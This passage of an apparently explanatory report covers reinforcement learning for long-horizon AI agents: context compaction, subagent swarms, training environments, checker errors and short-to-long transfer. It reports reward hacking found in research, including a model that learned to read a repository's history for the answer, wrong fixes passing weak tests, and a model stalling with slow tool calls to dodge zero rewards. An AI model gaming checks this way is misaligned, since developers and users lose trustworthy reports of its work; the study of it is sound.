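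This raised the average number of turns from 115 to 733 and the score on PaperBench, a test with 20 papers, from 38.6% to 55.9%. The agent had probably been stopping too early, since its attempts had averaged only about an hour and a half.

Liu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning in stages with progressively longer time limits. When time runs out, a judging model scores the code written so far, and the program splits the transcript into pieces as before. This raised the score by 6.7 points to 62.6%. Imitation had produced a much larger gain of 17.3 points, though a stronger agent may be harder to improve.

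*KLong* is one of the few papers to state how long training rollouts last, giving two hours as an example of a time limit. Short limits reduce the wait for a reward but favour work that earns partial credit quickly, so an experiment that would raise the score only after six hours earns no reward in a two-hour rollout.

### Handing work to other contexts

A model can plan ahead and do part of the work in a separate context, rather than wait until its context is nearly full and then compact it. *Scaling Long-Horizon Agent via Context Folding* uses reinforcement learning to train an agent that branches off for a subtask and returns with only a short summary of the outcome. The training adds rewards for dividing the task well and managing the context.

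Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, takes this further with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model limited to 8,000 tokens per context. One of the model's two tools reads a chosen part of a long document. The other gives a written subtask to a fresh copy of the model and returns the copy's answer.

If the order of the text doesn't matter, each agent splits its part of the document in half and gives each half to a copy of itself, until the parts are small enough to read. If the order matters, each agent reads the next part, updates a running result and passes the rest on.

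The model has to learn what the copies should report. Suppose the question is how many sections of a document contain more sentences with names than without. A copy that reads half a section can't answer this for the whole section, so the first agent has to ask for both counts for each section and add them up.

Sandlund taught these strategies through imitation of synthetic examples, because the untrained model divided up tasks so poorly that reinforcement learning was unlikely to find good ones with modest compute. It was also unclear what reward a copy should get and which other attempts GRPO should compare it with. A later attempt at reinforcement learning, in which a judging model scored the copies, was noisy and pushed the model towards simpler, less effective strategies.

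On OOLONG-synth, which requires totals and comparisons across a document, the small model scored 0.47 at 320,000 tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.48 with the whole document in its context. With only 30 questions at each length, this difference is too small to show which model is better. On a task that involves finding the most common words, the small model's accuracy fell from 1.00 at 10,000 tokens to 0.18 at 320,000, because the copies did not pass on enough of their counts. Delegation can therefore lose needed facts, as compaction can.

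### Kimi K2.5's agent swarm

*Kimi K2.5* describes how Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train a model to delegate. This model, the orchestrator, creates subagents, assigns them subtasks that run in parallel and combines their results. Each subagent has its own context and returns only the relevant output.

Moonshot trains only the orchestrator. The subagents are frozen earlier versions of the model, and the update treats their output like tool output. This avoids dividing credit among the subagents, since a correct final answer doesn't mean that every subagent did good work. Moonshot starts with small subagents to save compute and switches to larger ones later.

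The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ · (subagents created) + λ₂ · (share of subtasks finished) + task result

Without the first part, the orchestrator tends to end up doing everything itself. On its own, the first part would encourage the orchestrator to create many pointless subagents, so the second part rewards finished subtasks. Moonshot gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, after which the reward depends only on the result.

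To encourage useful parallel work, Moonshot limits the number of critical steps, meaning those on the longest path through the rollout:

critical steps = Σₜ (orchestrator's steps in stage t + steps of the slowest subagent in stage t)

Suppose the orchestrator spends one step assigning ten subtasks and one step writing the answer. Nine subagents need 12 steps each and the tenth needs 20. The rollout has 130 steps in total but only 1 + 20 + 1 = 22 critical steps. Splitting the longest subtask into two of ten steps each would reduce the number of critical steps to 14, but splitting one of the others instead would not reduce it. The measure treats all steps as equally long, so it can underestimate the delay from a subagent that runs a slow program.

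On WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts from the web, the swarm reached target scores 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, with the largest speedup at the highest target. The swarm's final score was 79.0%, compared with 72.7% for the single agent.

On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions, the swarm scored 78.4% and a single agent scored 60.6%. A single agent that discarded its history when the context filled up scored 74.9%. This achieved most of the 17.8-point gain without subagents, so the swarm's clearer advantage is speed.

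### Which length matters

An attempt split over four contexts is still one rollout, but its total tokens, longest context and longest chain of steps can differ widely. The table shows a hypothetical task with 100 steps of 2,000 tokens each, excluding prompts. In the compaction version, the model writes four summaries of 1,000 tokens each. In the subagent version, ten subagents do ten steps each, every assignment and report takes 500 tokens, and the final answer takes 1,000.

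| | Total tokens | Longest context | Longest chain of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One context | 200,000 | 200,000 | 100 |
| Compaction | 208,000 | 42,000 | 104 |
| Ten parallel subagents | 221,000 | 21,000 | 12 |

The total token count includes the text in every context, so it counts summaries and reports twice. OpenAI's "millions of tokens" is a total of this kind. The total largely determines the price of the rollout, the longest context determines how much memory the rollout needs, and the longest chain determines how long the training program waits.

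Splitting a task can also change how much work the model does. Xie and colleagues found that agents trained with SUPO took more and more turns, which increased the total work. In *CompactionRL*, the trained model made fewer tool calls than the starting model did with compaction, probably because better summaries helped it avoid repeating earlier work.

Parallel subagents can reduce the wait for long rollouts, whereas compaction doesn't, because each context depends on the one before. If subagents made a ten-hour rollout 4.5 times as fast, it would take about 2.2 hours, and with a lag limit of eight, updates could come every 17 minutes instead of every 75. But the 4.5-fold speedup comes from web searches that hardly depend on one another. In the date-bug example, the edit depends on the test results and the second test run depends on the edit, so extra agents would save little time.

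## Environments and checkers for tasks that take hours

Compaction and subagents let a model work past the end of one context window, but the model also needs tasks that require hours of work. Training on such a task takes an environment that resets to the same starting state, runs quickly in thousands of copies, and behaves like the real setting. It also takes a checker that rewards only good work. A code repository nearly meets all of these requirements, while an online shop and a laboratory experiment fall further short.

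| Requirement | Code repository | Online shop | Laboratory experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | Restore the container | Easy in a copy of the site, but orders on the real site remain | Clean the equipment and replace the samples |
| Many copies | Limited only by hardware | Easy with a copy, but the real shop can block agents | Every copy needs its own equipment and materials |
| Speed | Minutes for a test run | Seconds for a page, days for a delivery | Hours to weeks, depending on the chemistry or biology |
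| Realism | The agent edits real code | A copy may lack changing stock, other customers and fraud checks | Complete, unless the experiment is a simulation |
| Checking | Run the tests, which may be incomplete | Look up the order in the database | Measure the result, often several times because of noise |

### What gets harder as tasks lengthen

GRPO can compare attempts fairly only if they start from the same state. *ME-VLM* (2026), which describes training for robots and digital agents, therefore starts every attempt at a task from an equivalent snapshot and discards or resets the environment afterwards. Longer attempts build up more state. To resume an interrupted rollout, the system in *Belayer* (2026) has to restore the model's context, the files and the running processes, all from the same moment. It assumes a sandbox that blocks writes outside it. Restoring the sandbox can't undo an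 email that has already been sent, and an agent may send many during hours of office work.

The number of environment copies needed also grows with the duration of each rollout. To finish 512 rollouts an hour, a developer needs about 85 containers if each rollout takes ten minutes and 5,120 if each takes ten hours. Large developers can manage this for coding tasks. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that Moonshot can run more than 10,000 instances at once. Running ten-hour laboratory tasks at the same rate would require thousands of workbenches.

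Small faults matter more in long rollouts. *Learning on the job* (Feng, 2026) describes a run in which network problems made about 10% of tool calls fail. The model's responses became steadily shorter, although the reward contained no length penalty. If every failed call ruined the attempt, 59% of attempts with five calls would be unaffected (0.9⁵), but only 12% of those with 20 calls and 0.5% of those with 50. Agents can often retry a failed call, so the real penalty was probably milder, but it still favoured short attempts.

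In another of Feng's examples, the training program dropped rollouts that ran out of time. The model learned to respond to hard problems with a burst of slow tool calls, which used up the time limit and avoided a reward of zero. Leaving out cut-off responses had helped DAPO in mathematics, but with slow tools it let the model keep failed attempts out of training.

Some differences between a training environment and the real one do no harm. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Complete Must an Environment Be to Train a Capable GUI Agent?*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in simulated phone apps. They simplified the apps in one respect at a time and tested every trained model in the complete apps.

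| Training environment | Success in the complete apps |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.7% |
| Complete apps | 51.6% |
| Checker accepts only one route to the goal | 41.1% |
| At most two unrelated records in each list | 47.3% to 49.7% |
| Features the task doesn't need removed | 56.1% |

The models trained on shortened lists were ahead halfway through training and behind at the end, so a short trial would have favoured the wrong environment.

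The gain from removing features came entirely from tasks whose own training apps had not changed. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the update counting every model response equally, which gave a rollout of twelve responses four times the influence of a rollout of three. In the complete apps, the model sometimes succeeded after a long detour through features it didn't need, and those detours dominated the updates. In a follow-up experiment that counted every rollout equally, training on the complete apps worked better than training on the reduced ones. Removing features may therefore help only when the training method gives long rollouts too much weight.

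### Patel's argument about repeatable tasks

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that a task must be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel against a simulator that always starts and responds the same way. A thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a repository, but they can't all practise checking out on Amazon, because the company would detect and block them.

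Patel's evidence is that models have improved more slowly at operating ordinary websites and apps than at coding, even though it is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item. He acknowledges other possible causes, including a shortage of good training data with images and how much context video takes up, so the comparison fits his argument but doesn't show that repeatability is the cause of the slower progress.

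The argument is stronger for founding a company, winning a court case or running an election campaign. An attempt takes months or years, and nobody can go back to the day of a decision and try the alternative. This rules out assigning credit by branching from a saved state, and it rules out running groups of attempts from the same start. Patel concludes that models will need to learn from far fewer examples.

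Patel largely accepts the argument that AI will soon build good simulators of websites cheaply, and notes that rebuilding a complex application is also a useful coding task to train on. But copying the software isn't enough to simulate an election, because the simulator would also have to predict how voters and opponents react.

The better reply is that developers may not need a simulator for every occupation. If a model learns from repeatable tasks how to plan, recover from mistakes and pick up new skills within a session, it can apply those abilities to a campaign it has never practised. Patel says the laboratories are betting on this and considers the outcome an open empirical question. On this view, his objection applies only to skills that a model can't pick up this way, and nobody has shown how many there are.

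Repeatability is also a matter of degree. A developer can replay historical prices as often as necessary, provided the agent's trades would have been too small to affect them, although Patel lists a profitable day of trading among the things a data centre can't recreate.

### What environments and tasks cost

For a 2026 article in Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at companies that build environments and at laboratories that use them. Several put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. Especially complex software tasks can cost $20,000, but this is rare. Exclusive rights cost roughly four to five times as much as shared ones.

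A copy of a website costs about $20,000, according to Kourabi and Patel, who report that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like Slack, the workplace chat app. One copy can support hundreds of tasks. At 300 tasks per copy, the Slack copy would cost $1,000 per task and the website copy about $67. Erdil and colleagues estimate that the compute spent on one task costs $2,400, which is comparable to the Slack figure.

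The interviews contain no separate prices for tasks that take hours, but the cost of human labour sets a rough minimum. If models never succeed at a task, a developer can't tell whether it is hard or impossible. One interviewee's solution is to have another expert solve it without seeing the answer. For an eight-hour task and an expert paid $100 an hour, this costs $800, excluding the cost of writing the task and its checker.

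The interviewees most often named resistance to reward hacking as the mark of a good environment. Several wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. They described quality control as the main obstacle to producing more tasks. Finding experts is easier than supervising them and making sure they don't hand the work to a language model. One laboratory researcher complained that many website copies are too buggy to be useful. Sellers have an interest in describing good environments as scarce, but researchers on the buying side raised the same concerns.

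### Why checker errors hurt hard tasks most

Suppose 5% of attempts at a task truly succeed, and the checker accepts all of these but also 3% of the failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 succeed and 950 fail. The checker accepts about 28.5 of the failures, so it rewards 78.5 attempts, of which 36% are wrong. In general, with a true success rate p and a false acceptance rate f:

share of rewarded attempts that are wrong = (1 − p) · f / (p + (1 − p) · f)

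The same checker does far more damage on harder tasks:

| True success rate | Rewarded attempts that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 2.5% | 54% |
| 0.7% | 81% |
| 0% | 100% |

This checker would give four out of five of its rewards to failed attempts on the earlier 500-step task, which had a success rate of 0.7%. An impossible task would have a pass rate of 3%, enough to meet the minimum that Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted.

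How much harm this does depends on which failures the checker accepts. If every failure had the same 3% chance of being accepted, true successes would still earn more on average. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the average policy gradient would point in the same direction and be 3% smaller. The errors would mainly add noise, which a larger batch can reduce.

Real checkers tend to accept particular kinds of failure. Suppose all 28.5 wrongly accepted attempts use the same shortcut. The shortcut earns a reward every time, while the other attempts succeed only about 5% of the time. Training then makes the shortcut more common, and a larger batch only makes this effect more consistent.

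When the data company Snowflake trained a 9-billion-parameter model on software repairs, the containers held each repository's full version history, including the later commit with the correct fix. The share of rollouts in which the model searched that history rose from about 5% to 99% within 200 steps. Longer rollouts probably increase the risk that a model learns such shortcuts, because it has more time to find them and training has fewer honest successes to reinforce instead.

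A checker can also reject correct work. In one group from the phone-app experiment, seven of eight attempts deleted an alarm as instructed, six through the edit screen and one with a long press. The single-route checker accepted only the long press. Wang and colleagues calculate that the long press received an advantage of 2.475, while the other six successes each received −0.354, the same as the failure. If the checker in the 5% example also rejected 30% of true successes, the share of wrong rewards would rise from 36% to 45%.

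### The Arctic-SWE audit

Software tasks are plentiful because developers can extract them automatically from public repositories. According to Kourabi and Patel, one collection, SWE-rebench, started with 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). A language model worked out how to install each program, and the pipeline kept a task if at least one test failed before the change and all the failing tests passed after it. This left 21,336 tasks. DeepSeek used a similar number, 24,667, to train V3.2.

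This procedure confirms that the tests accept the right fix, but it doesn't run them on wrong fixes. In one SWE-rebench task, the agent must rename `EnumMeta` to `EnumType` to match a change in Python. The tests check only that the new name exists, and Snowflake found that a one-line alias passes all 20 without renaming anything.

In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 21,099 tasks from SWE-rebench and two other public collections. For each task that passed the usual validation, they gave an agent the reference fix, the tests and a command line. The agent wrote plausible wrong fixes and ran the tests on them. Of the 17,861 validated tasks, 5,351 (30%) gave full reward to a wrong fix. Other tasks failed the audit because the tests were too strict or covered the wrong behaviour, or because the reference fix didn't solve the stated problem. The audit kept 7,500 tasks, including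 1,233 whose descriptions the agent rewrote to mention everything the tests require.

The 30% is the share of tasks for which a deliberate search found a wrong fix that passes. It is not a false acceptance rate, because ordinary attempts may seldom produce such a fix. But reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward, so wrong fixes that pass may become common during training even if they are rare at first.

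To measure the effect of filtering, Liu and colleagues trained one 4-billion-parameter model on the 7,500 tasks that passed the audit and another on 7,500 that failed it. The model trained on the tasks that passed scored 1.3 to 7.5 points higher on SWE-bench Verified at all five checkpoints. Filtering an ordinary collection would probably help less, because it contains both kinds of task.

A second experiment isolated the effect of the tests. The agent strengthened the weak ones, and Liu and colleagues compared training on the same 4,889 tasks with the old tests and with the new ones.

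| | Original tests | Stronger tests |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | At most 55.5% in 350 steps | 59.1% after 200 steps |
| Tasks solved in all eight attempts at some point by step 250 | 40.9% | 29.0% |

With stronger tests, the model appeared to learn less during training but did better on new problems. Liu and colleagues attribute the 12-point gap in the second row to false successes. If they are right, more than a quarter of the model's apparent successes under the original tests were false.

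Better data mattered less than a stable training method. Training on unfiltered tasks from one collection raised the same model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 47.4% to 62.0%, while training on audited tasks from all three collections raised it to 65.0%. On one version of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, both trained models scored 38.3%. Most of these comparisons use a single training run for each condition.

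### New sources of long tasks

Most automatically built tasks are short. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) had the same model attempt 300 tasks from each of several public collections of command-line work. The average attempt took between about 4 and 16 turns, depending on the collection. Their system, TerminalHorizon, produced 1,535 environments with an average of 52.8 turns.

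A generated task is often shorter than its description suggests, because the program that builds the environment has already done some of the work. For example, the task might be to write a core function that the supplied files already contain, so the agent only has to change one constant. TerminalHorizon checks for this by giving each new task to an agent that did not help build it. It compares the agent's actions with the intended work, removes whatever made a step unnecessary and repeats the test. It then extends finished tasks with new requirements that depend on earlier results.

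Zou and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,852 transcripts from these environments and report a gain of 14.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Because the model learned by imitating a stronger one, its training did not reward it for exploiting weaknesses in the checkers. Reinforcement learning would, which makes it a much harder test of the checkers, and the Arctic-SWE audit is a reason to expect some of them to fail.

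Much professional work has no test suite. Brown (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Without Verifiable Rewards*, proposes learning from records of real use, simulators and judgements in hindsight when people can recognize good work afterwards but can't fully define it in advance. A common method is a rubric, a list of criteria that a judging model marks as met or unmet. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) gives the example of a memo that must separate what a company's board can approve now from what still needs a lawyer's clearance. The judging model rejects good memos if a criterion requires a particular phrase, and accepts memos that leave out half of the answer if the criterion only requires a "useful" update.

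Paper Instruments considered building tasks from real users' requests, but these contain unstated assumptions. A user who asks about the ten largest medical technology companies may mean the largest by revenue, and a rubric based on that request would penalize an equally good answer that ranks them by market value. Tasks written by experts avoid this problem but are expensive, so the company generated all of its tasks. It reports an average gain of 4.1 points over the starting model on six benchmarks of professional work.

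A rubric reduces the effect of random checker errors. If a judge wrongly accepts 3% of unmet criteria, a worthless memo scores about 3% instead of occasionally getting the full reward. This holds only if the errors are independent. A fluent memo with a false premise could mislead the judge on most criteria at once.

### A football season as an environment

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) is an environment for a task that would take a year in reality. An agent receives a sum of money and bets on the 2023–24 English Premier League season, one matchday at a time. It gets historical statistics and real bookmakers' odds, writes its own prediction models, and places at least one bet per matchday before seeing the results. A season takes 500 to 1,000 tool calls. The benchmark comes from General Reasoning, whose platform offers more than 350 environments. The company's founders,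 Taylor and Taylor, argue that the industry has too few long, open-ended, realistic tasks.

The reward after each matchday is

rₜ = log(Wₜ₊₁ / Wₜ)

where Wₜ is the agent's money before matchday t. These rewards add up to the logarithm of the final sum divided by the initial one. The checker only does arithmetic on known results, so it makes no errors of the kind that affect software tests.

Every model that Grady and colleagues tested lost money on average over five attempts. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, lost 8%. Only 3 of 25 attempts made a profit. The rules allow penny bets, so an agent that staked one penny on each of the 120 matchdays would have lost at most £1.20, or about 0.5% of the season's starting £220. The models were therefore poor at recognizing when they had no advantage over the bookmakers. These results came out in April 2026, and stronger models have appeared since.

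Even frequent, exact rewards can be a poor training signal if they depend on luck. For example, a skilled bettor might make 120 bets in a season at even odds, each staking 1% of the initial money with an expected profit of 2% of the stake. The expected gain over the season is 2.4%, but the standard deviation is about 11%, so the bettor would lose money in roughly four seasons out of ten.

Replaying the same season doesn't average out this luck, because the match results stay the same. A model could simply learn which teams won. KellyBench offers three other seasons for training, and Grady and colleagues suggest that a judging model could penalize agents for departing from rule-based strategies. They chose football over general trading because an offline copy of everything an investor could have known on a given day is hard to build without leaking later information or leaving out too much.

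### Training without resets

Resets make training easier but less like real work, where each task starts from the results of the previous one. Farrahi and Mahmood (2026) warn in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* that frequent resets speed up learning but can hold back a robot's long-term performance in the real world.

Regular resets can help an agent learn. In an early experiment from *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an agent was trained to make a salad in a small simulated world. It solved 12% of the test tasks with regular resets, but none when trained without them, because it often got stuck in corners or in areas with nothing to collect.

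Roboticists have looked for ways to avoid resetting equipment by hand. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) lists approaches such as training a second policy to undo the first one's work and choosing tasks so that one ends where another begins. In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents write the reset routine. In one case, the robot pulls a graphics card out of a motherboard so that it can practise inserting the card again. A laboratory could use such routines to put equipment back in place, but they would not recover a used sample.

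Phones are harder to reset than software but easier to reset than laboratories. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) reports that a full reset takes several minutes, so its system usually returns to the home screen after each task instead. Files from earlier tasks stay on the phone, and even a full reset can't undo a post on social media. The paper treats this clutter as useful practice for real devices. The system still fully resets the phones from time to time, because a task becomes trivial when its goal is already met.

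A compromise is to reset between chains of tasks instead of between single tasks. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) generates chains in web applications, such as creating an email label, renaming it and applying it to a message. A program checks the application after each step. Earlier actions affect later steps, but a developer can still restore the starting state and run the chain many times. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, similarly train models to work through a long sequence of tasks in one environment and carry over what they have learned about it.

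None of this helps when the environment contains a real person. Feng points out that a recorded customer-support conversation shows only how the customer reacted to the reply they received. GRPO therefore has no second attempt to compare. Methods that use one rollout per task, such as SAO, avoid this problem, but their critic would have to predict how a particular customer's case was likely to end. Feng says models might also learn from customers' written comments, but that no general method for this exists yet.

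### Transfer from simulated to real settings

Many published tests of transfer move a model from one artificial setting to another. The phone-app experiment measured transfer from simplified apps to complete ones, but the complete apps were also simulations. Liu and colleagues trained only on Python programs, and their 4-billion-parameter model gained 21.8 points on a multilingual version of SWE-bench Pro and 21.5 on its Python part. This is good evidence that repair skills carry over between languages, but weaker evidence about how they would carry over to a working software team, where requirements change halfway through and colleagues have to review the code.

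*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents DreamGym, a system that replaces the real environment with a simulated one. It is meant to address the cost of real rollouts, the limited variety of tasks and unreliable rewards. VentureBeat reports that DreamGym substantially improved training, including in tests where the agent had to apply what it had learned in simulation to real settings. For rollouts of several hours, a simulator of this kind would also have to stay consistent over hundreds of turns, so that, for example, a file the agent deleted at turn 3 is still missing at turn 300.

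Feng's alternative is to train the model inside the customer's own software, with the tools and procedures it will use at work. This removes most of the gap between training and use. But the developer no longer controls how an attempt unfolds and often can't repeat it, which makes this environment one of the hardest to learn from.

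## Whether training on short rollouts carries over to long tasks

A developer who can't build or afford ten-hour training tasks may not need them if a model trained on 20-minute rollouts also does well on ten-hour tasks. The noise, cost and waiting time of training would then depend on the length of the 20-minute rollouts. With a lag limit of eight updates, 20-minute rollouts allow an update every 2.5 minutes, so 1,000 updates take at least 42 hours, compared with 52 days for ten-hour rollouts. If the skill doesn't carry over, training for longer tasks requires longer rollouts, which increase the noise, cost and waiting time.

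Carry-over can mean that training on short rollouts improves a model's performance on long tasks or, more strongly, that the model is as reliable at each step of a long task as it is in a short one. Even with equal reliability per step, the model would succeed less often on long tasks because it has more chances to fail. If errors are independent, a model that completes 95% of 50-step tasks would complete about 60% of 500-step tasks (0.95¹⁰). A drop in success is evidence against the stronger kind of carry-over only if it is larger than the extra steps alone would cause.

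*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the stronger kind is possible for agents that try to reach a given goal. Under certain assumptions, it holds for a policy that acts the same way whether it is given the final goal or a suitable waypoint. A software agent would meet this condition if it repaired a date parser the same way whether the repair was the whole task or step 40 of a larger one.

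### Lambert's argument and the opposing case

In *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, published in his newsletter Interconnects in June 2025, Nathan Lambert argued that developers were already relying on training with short rollouts to carry over to longer tasks. He wrote that training on mathematics and code then generated 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer, while the tasks people hoped to train on next would need 1 million to 100 million.

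Lambert's main example is Deep Research, an agent that OpenAI said it had trained on tasks requiring a browser and Python, using the methods behind its first reasoning model, o1. Lambert takes this to mean that training made the model more robust at the individual tasks within a long job, and that prompting and a longer running time then let it combine these skills over the whole job.

OpenAI's description doesn't settle the question, and Moonshot cites the same product as a success of end-to-end training. Developers have lengthened their rollouts since Lambert wrote, for example in training Kimi K3 and GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max. Lambert's account of training practice is therefore partly out of date, though these models may still have learned much of their behaviour on long tasks by training on shorter ones.

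Lambert was only slightly pessimistic about training on much longer tasks. In mathematics, simply training models on final answers worked better than rewarding intermediate steps, which had once seemed the most promising method. The same could happen with rollouts of millions of tokens. Lambert's doubts came partly from robotics, where the best methods don't train on tasks end to end, and partly from the difficulty of running many attempts at hard tasks.

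The argument for full-length training is that short tasks don't exercise some of the abilities that long tasks need. An agent on a 20-minute task never has to discover that a decision it made five hours ago was wrong, or work out which of 40 changed files caused a new failure. Short training can also teach habits that hurt performance on longer tasks. Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Cache*, point out that only attempts that finish within the length cap earn a reward, so a model may learn to stop early even when it has more room. If it continues past the cap, it has to work from text unlike anything it saw in training, and often becomes repetitive.

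### The same rules with more steps

Long tasks are usually harder in other ways too, which makes it difficult to isolate the effect of length. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) built tasks with the same decision rules and reasoning that differed only in the number of actions required. In Sudoku, they varied the number of empty cells, according to *horizon length*, labindex's short note on the study. They also used the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and the simulated store WebShop. Most of the experiments used a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

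Increasing the task's length alone made reinforcement learning severely unstable. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of finding successful attempts and working out which actions in them deserve credit. Letting the model combine several actions into one, such as filling three cells in a single turn, made training stable again and raised the success rate. Dividing the puzzle into subgoals, such as completing one 3 × 3 block, also helped.

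Having fewer turns does not by itself explain why merging actions works. If a model gets each cell wrong 2% of the time, it fills 45 cells correctly in 40% of attempts, whether it fills one cell per turn or three. Merging must therefore reduce the errors per cell or make training more effective, for example by dividing the credit among fewer turns. The recovery from instability suggests that more effective training was at least part of the reason.

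Models trained with shortened horizons also did better on longer versions of the tasks. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that a model trained on Sudoku puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could still solve some with 45. The skill didn't extend to puzzles that needed a technique it hadn't seen in training. A Sudoku board shows everything that matters for the next move, so a long puzzle doesn't require the agent to remember much more than a short one.

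labindex adds that lengthening the horizon again during training eventually caused a collapse. That is a problem for the natural plan of starting with short tasks and finishing with long ones, although other experiments have made such a plan work.

### Chaining short problems

In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) built long tasks from short ones by linking problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, so that each depended on the answer to the one before. In one example, a babysitter earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes, which comes to $10. The next problem sets the price of a wallet at ten times that answer and asks how much more money a girl needs to buy it, which is $5. The third uses the 5 as the number of pages in a letter and asks how many pages someone writes in a year. The model earns a reward only for the correct final answer, 1,040.

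They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a curriculum that went from single problems to chains of five, with 200 training steps at each length. The table shows the percentage of test chains solved by this model and by models trained in other ways with the same compute.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
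| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 3.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Random mix of one to five | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Curriculum from one to five | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 9.8 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

Training on single problems hardly helped with chains of problems. The starting model solved 82.8% of single problems. If its errors were independent, it would have solved 68.5% of chains of two, about twice the share it actually solved. Motwani and colleagues conclude that chains require separate skills, such as keeping track of intermediate values, and that training on single problems doesn't teach them.

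The curriculum carried over only weakly to chains of six to eight problems, which were not included in training. If the model's errors were independent, its accuracy on single problems would imply a 40% success rate on chains of six, but it solved 3.5%. With 128 attempts per chain, it also solved more of these longer chains than the starting model did, so training did more than raise the success rate on chains the starting model could already solve.

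Accuracy also improved on other kinds of problems. On AIME 2024, it rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after ordinary training on GSM8K. On a set of logic problems, it rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, while ordinary training lowered it to 12.4%.

The poor result for the random mix is surprising because ScaleLogic trained successfully on a mixture of easy and hard puzzles. It may be due more to this set-up than to mixing in general.

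### Why direct training can need exponentially large batches

Motwani and colleagues support the curriculum with a proof. In their model, the probability that step j is correct, given that all earlier steps were, is

qⱼ = p · σⱼ

Here p is the reliability on a single problem and σⱼ is the extra reliability needed at depth j. The probability of completing the whole chain is the product of all the q's. When the only reward comes at the end, the update's signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to the batch size times this probability.

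If each step has a 50% chance of being correct at the start of training, a ten-step chain succeeds once in 1,024 attempts and a 20-step chain about once in a million. Training directly on 20 steps then needs a batch 1,024 times as large as training on ten to get an equally clear update, and the required batch size grows exponentially with the number of steps.

With the curriculum, the model masters chains of one length before moving to longer ones. To complete a ten-step chain half the time, it must get each step right about 93% of the time, and for a 20-step chain about 97%. As errors become rarer, the model needs more attempts to learn from them, but the required batch size grows only in proportion to the number of steps, so it about doubles from ten steps to 20.

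The proof depends on strong assumptions:

- Every step starts with a probability of success that is bounded away from both 0 and 1.
- The model has separate parameters for each depth, so training at shallower depths can't improve σⱼ.
- The model doesn't forget earlier depths as it moves on.

A real language model uses the same weights at every depth. The success rate also doesn't fall exponentially on some tasks, such as ScaleLogic's puzzles, where the model can guess.

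The second assumption also means that the proof doesn't support stopping at short tasks. Under this assumption, a model can't learn the skill for depth 20 by training at depth 10, so the curriculum still has to include every length up to the target. Its benefit is that training doesn't have to begin with the longest tasks. Training on chains of five can still improve results on chains of six in this model, because better reliability at the first five steps raises the chance of reaching the sixth.

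A developer may not need equal amounts of data at every length. Motwani and colleagues got similar accuracy when short chains made up a moderately larger share of the training data, though the model processed more tokens in training. This would be useful if long tasks are expensive to build and compute is easier to get.

*R-Horizon* (2025) chains existing problems in a similar way and reports that training on the chains also made models better at dividing their thinking between problems. Chained problems are easy to grade because the checker only has to compare the last answer. But their steps are laid out in advance, while an agent repairing a large program has to work out the steps itself.

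### Reasoning past the training length

Wu and colleagues report the largest gap between training and test lengths. Their method, Reasoning Cache, applies compaction to single answers. The model reasons for up to 16,000 tokens, summarizes its progress in one or two paragraphs and continues from the summary, so each stretch of reasoning stays within a length used in training.

During training, the model goes through three such rounds per problem. It then makes several attempts from some of the resulting summaries, and each attempt earns a reward if its answer is correct. The program stores the summaries and reuses them as starting points, so the model practises the later rounds of a long attempt without generating the whole attempt each time.

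A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored about 40% on the November 2025 HMMT, a mathematics competition, with 16,000 tokens per problem. With 512,000 tokens, 32 times as many, it scored almost 70%. Wu and colleagues report that earlier methods stopped improving at about three to four times the training length.

Much of the gain came from the summaries themselves, as the scores on the same competition show.

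| Model | Token budget | HMMT score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, one continuous answer | 16,000 | 39.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, one continuous answer | 32,000 | 48.3% |
| Starting model with summaries | 192,000 | 56.7% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, then summaries | 192,000 | 60.2% |
| Reasoning Cache training with summaries | 192,000 | 66.3% |

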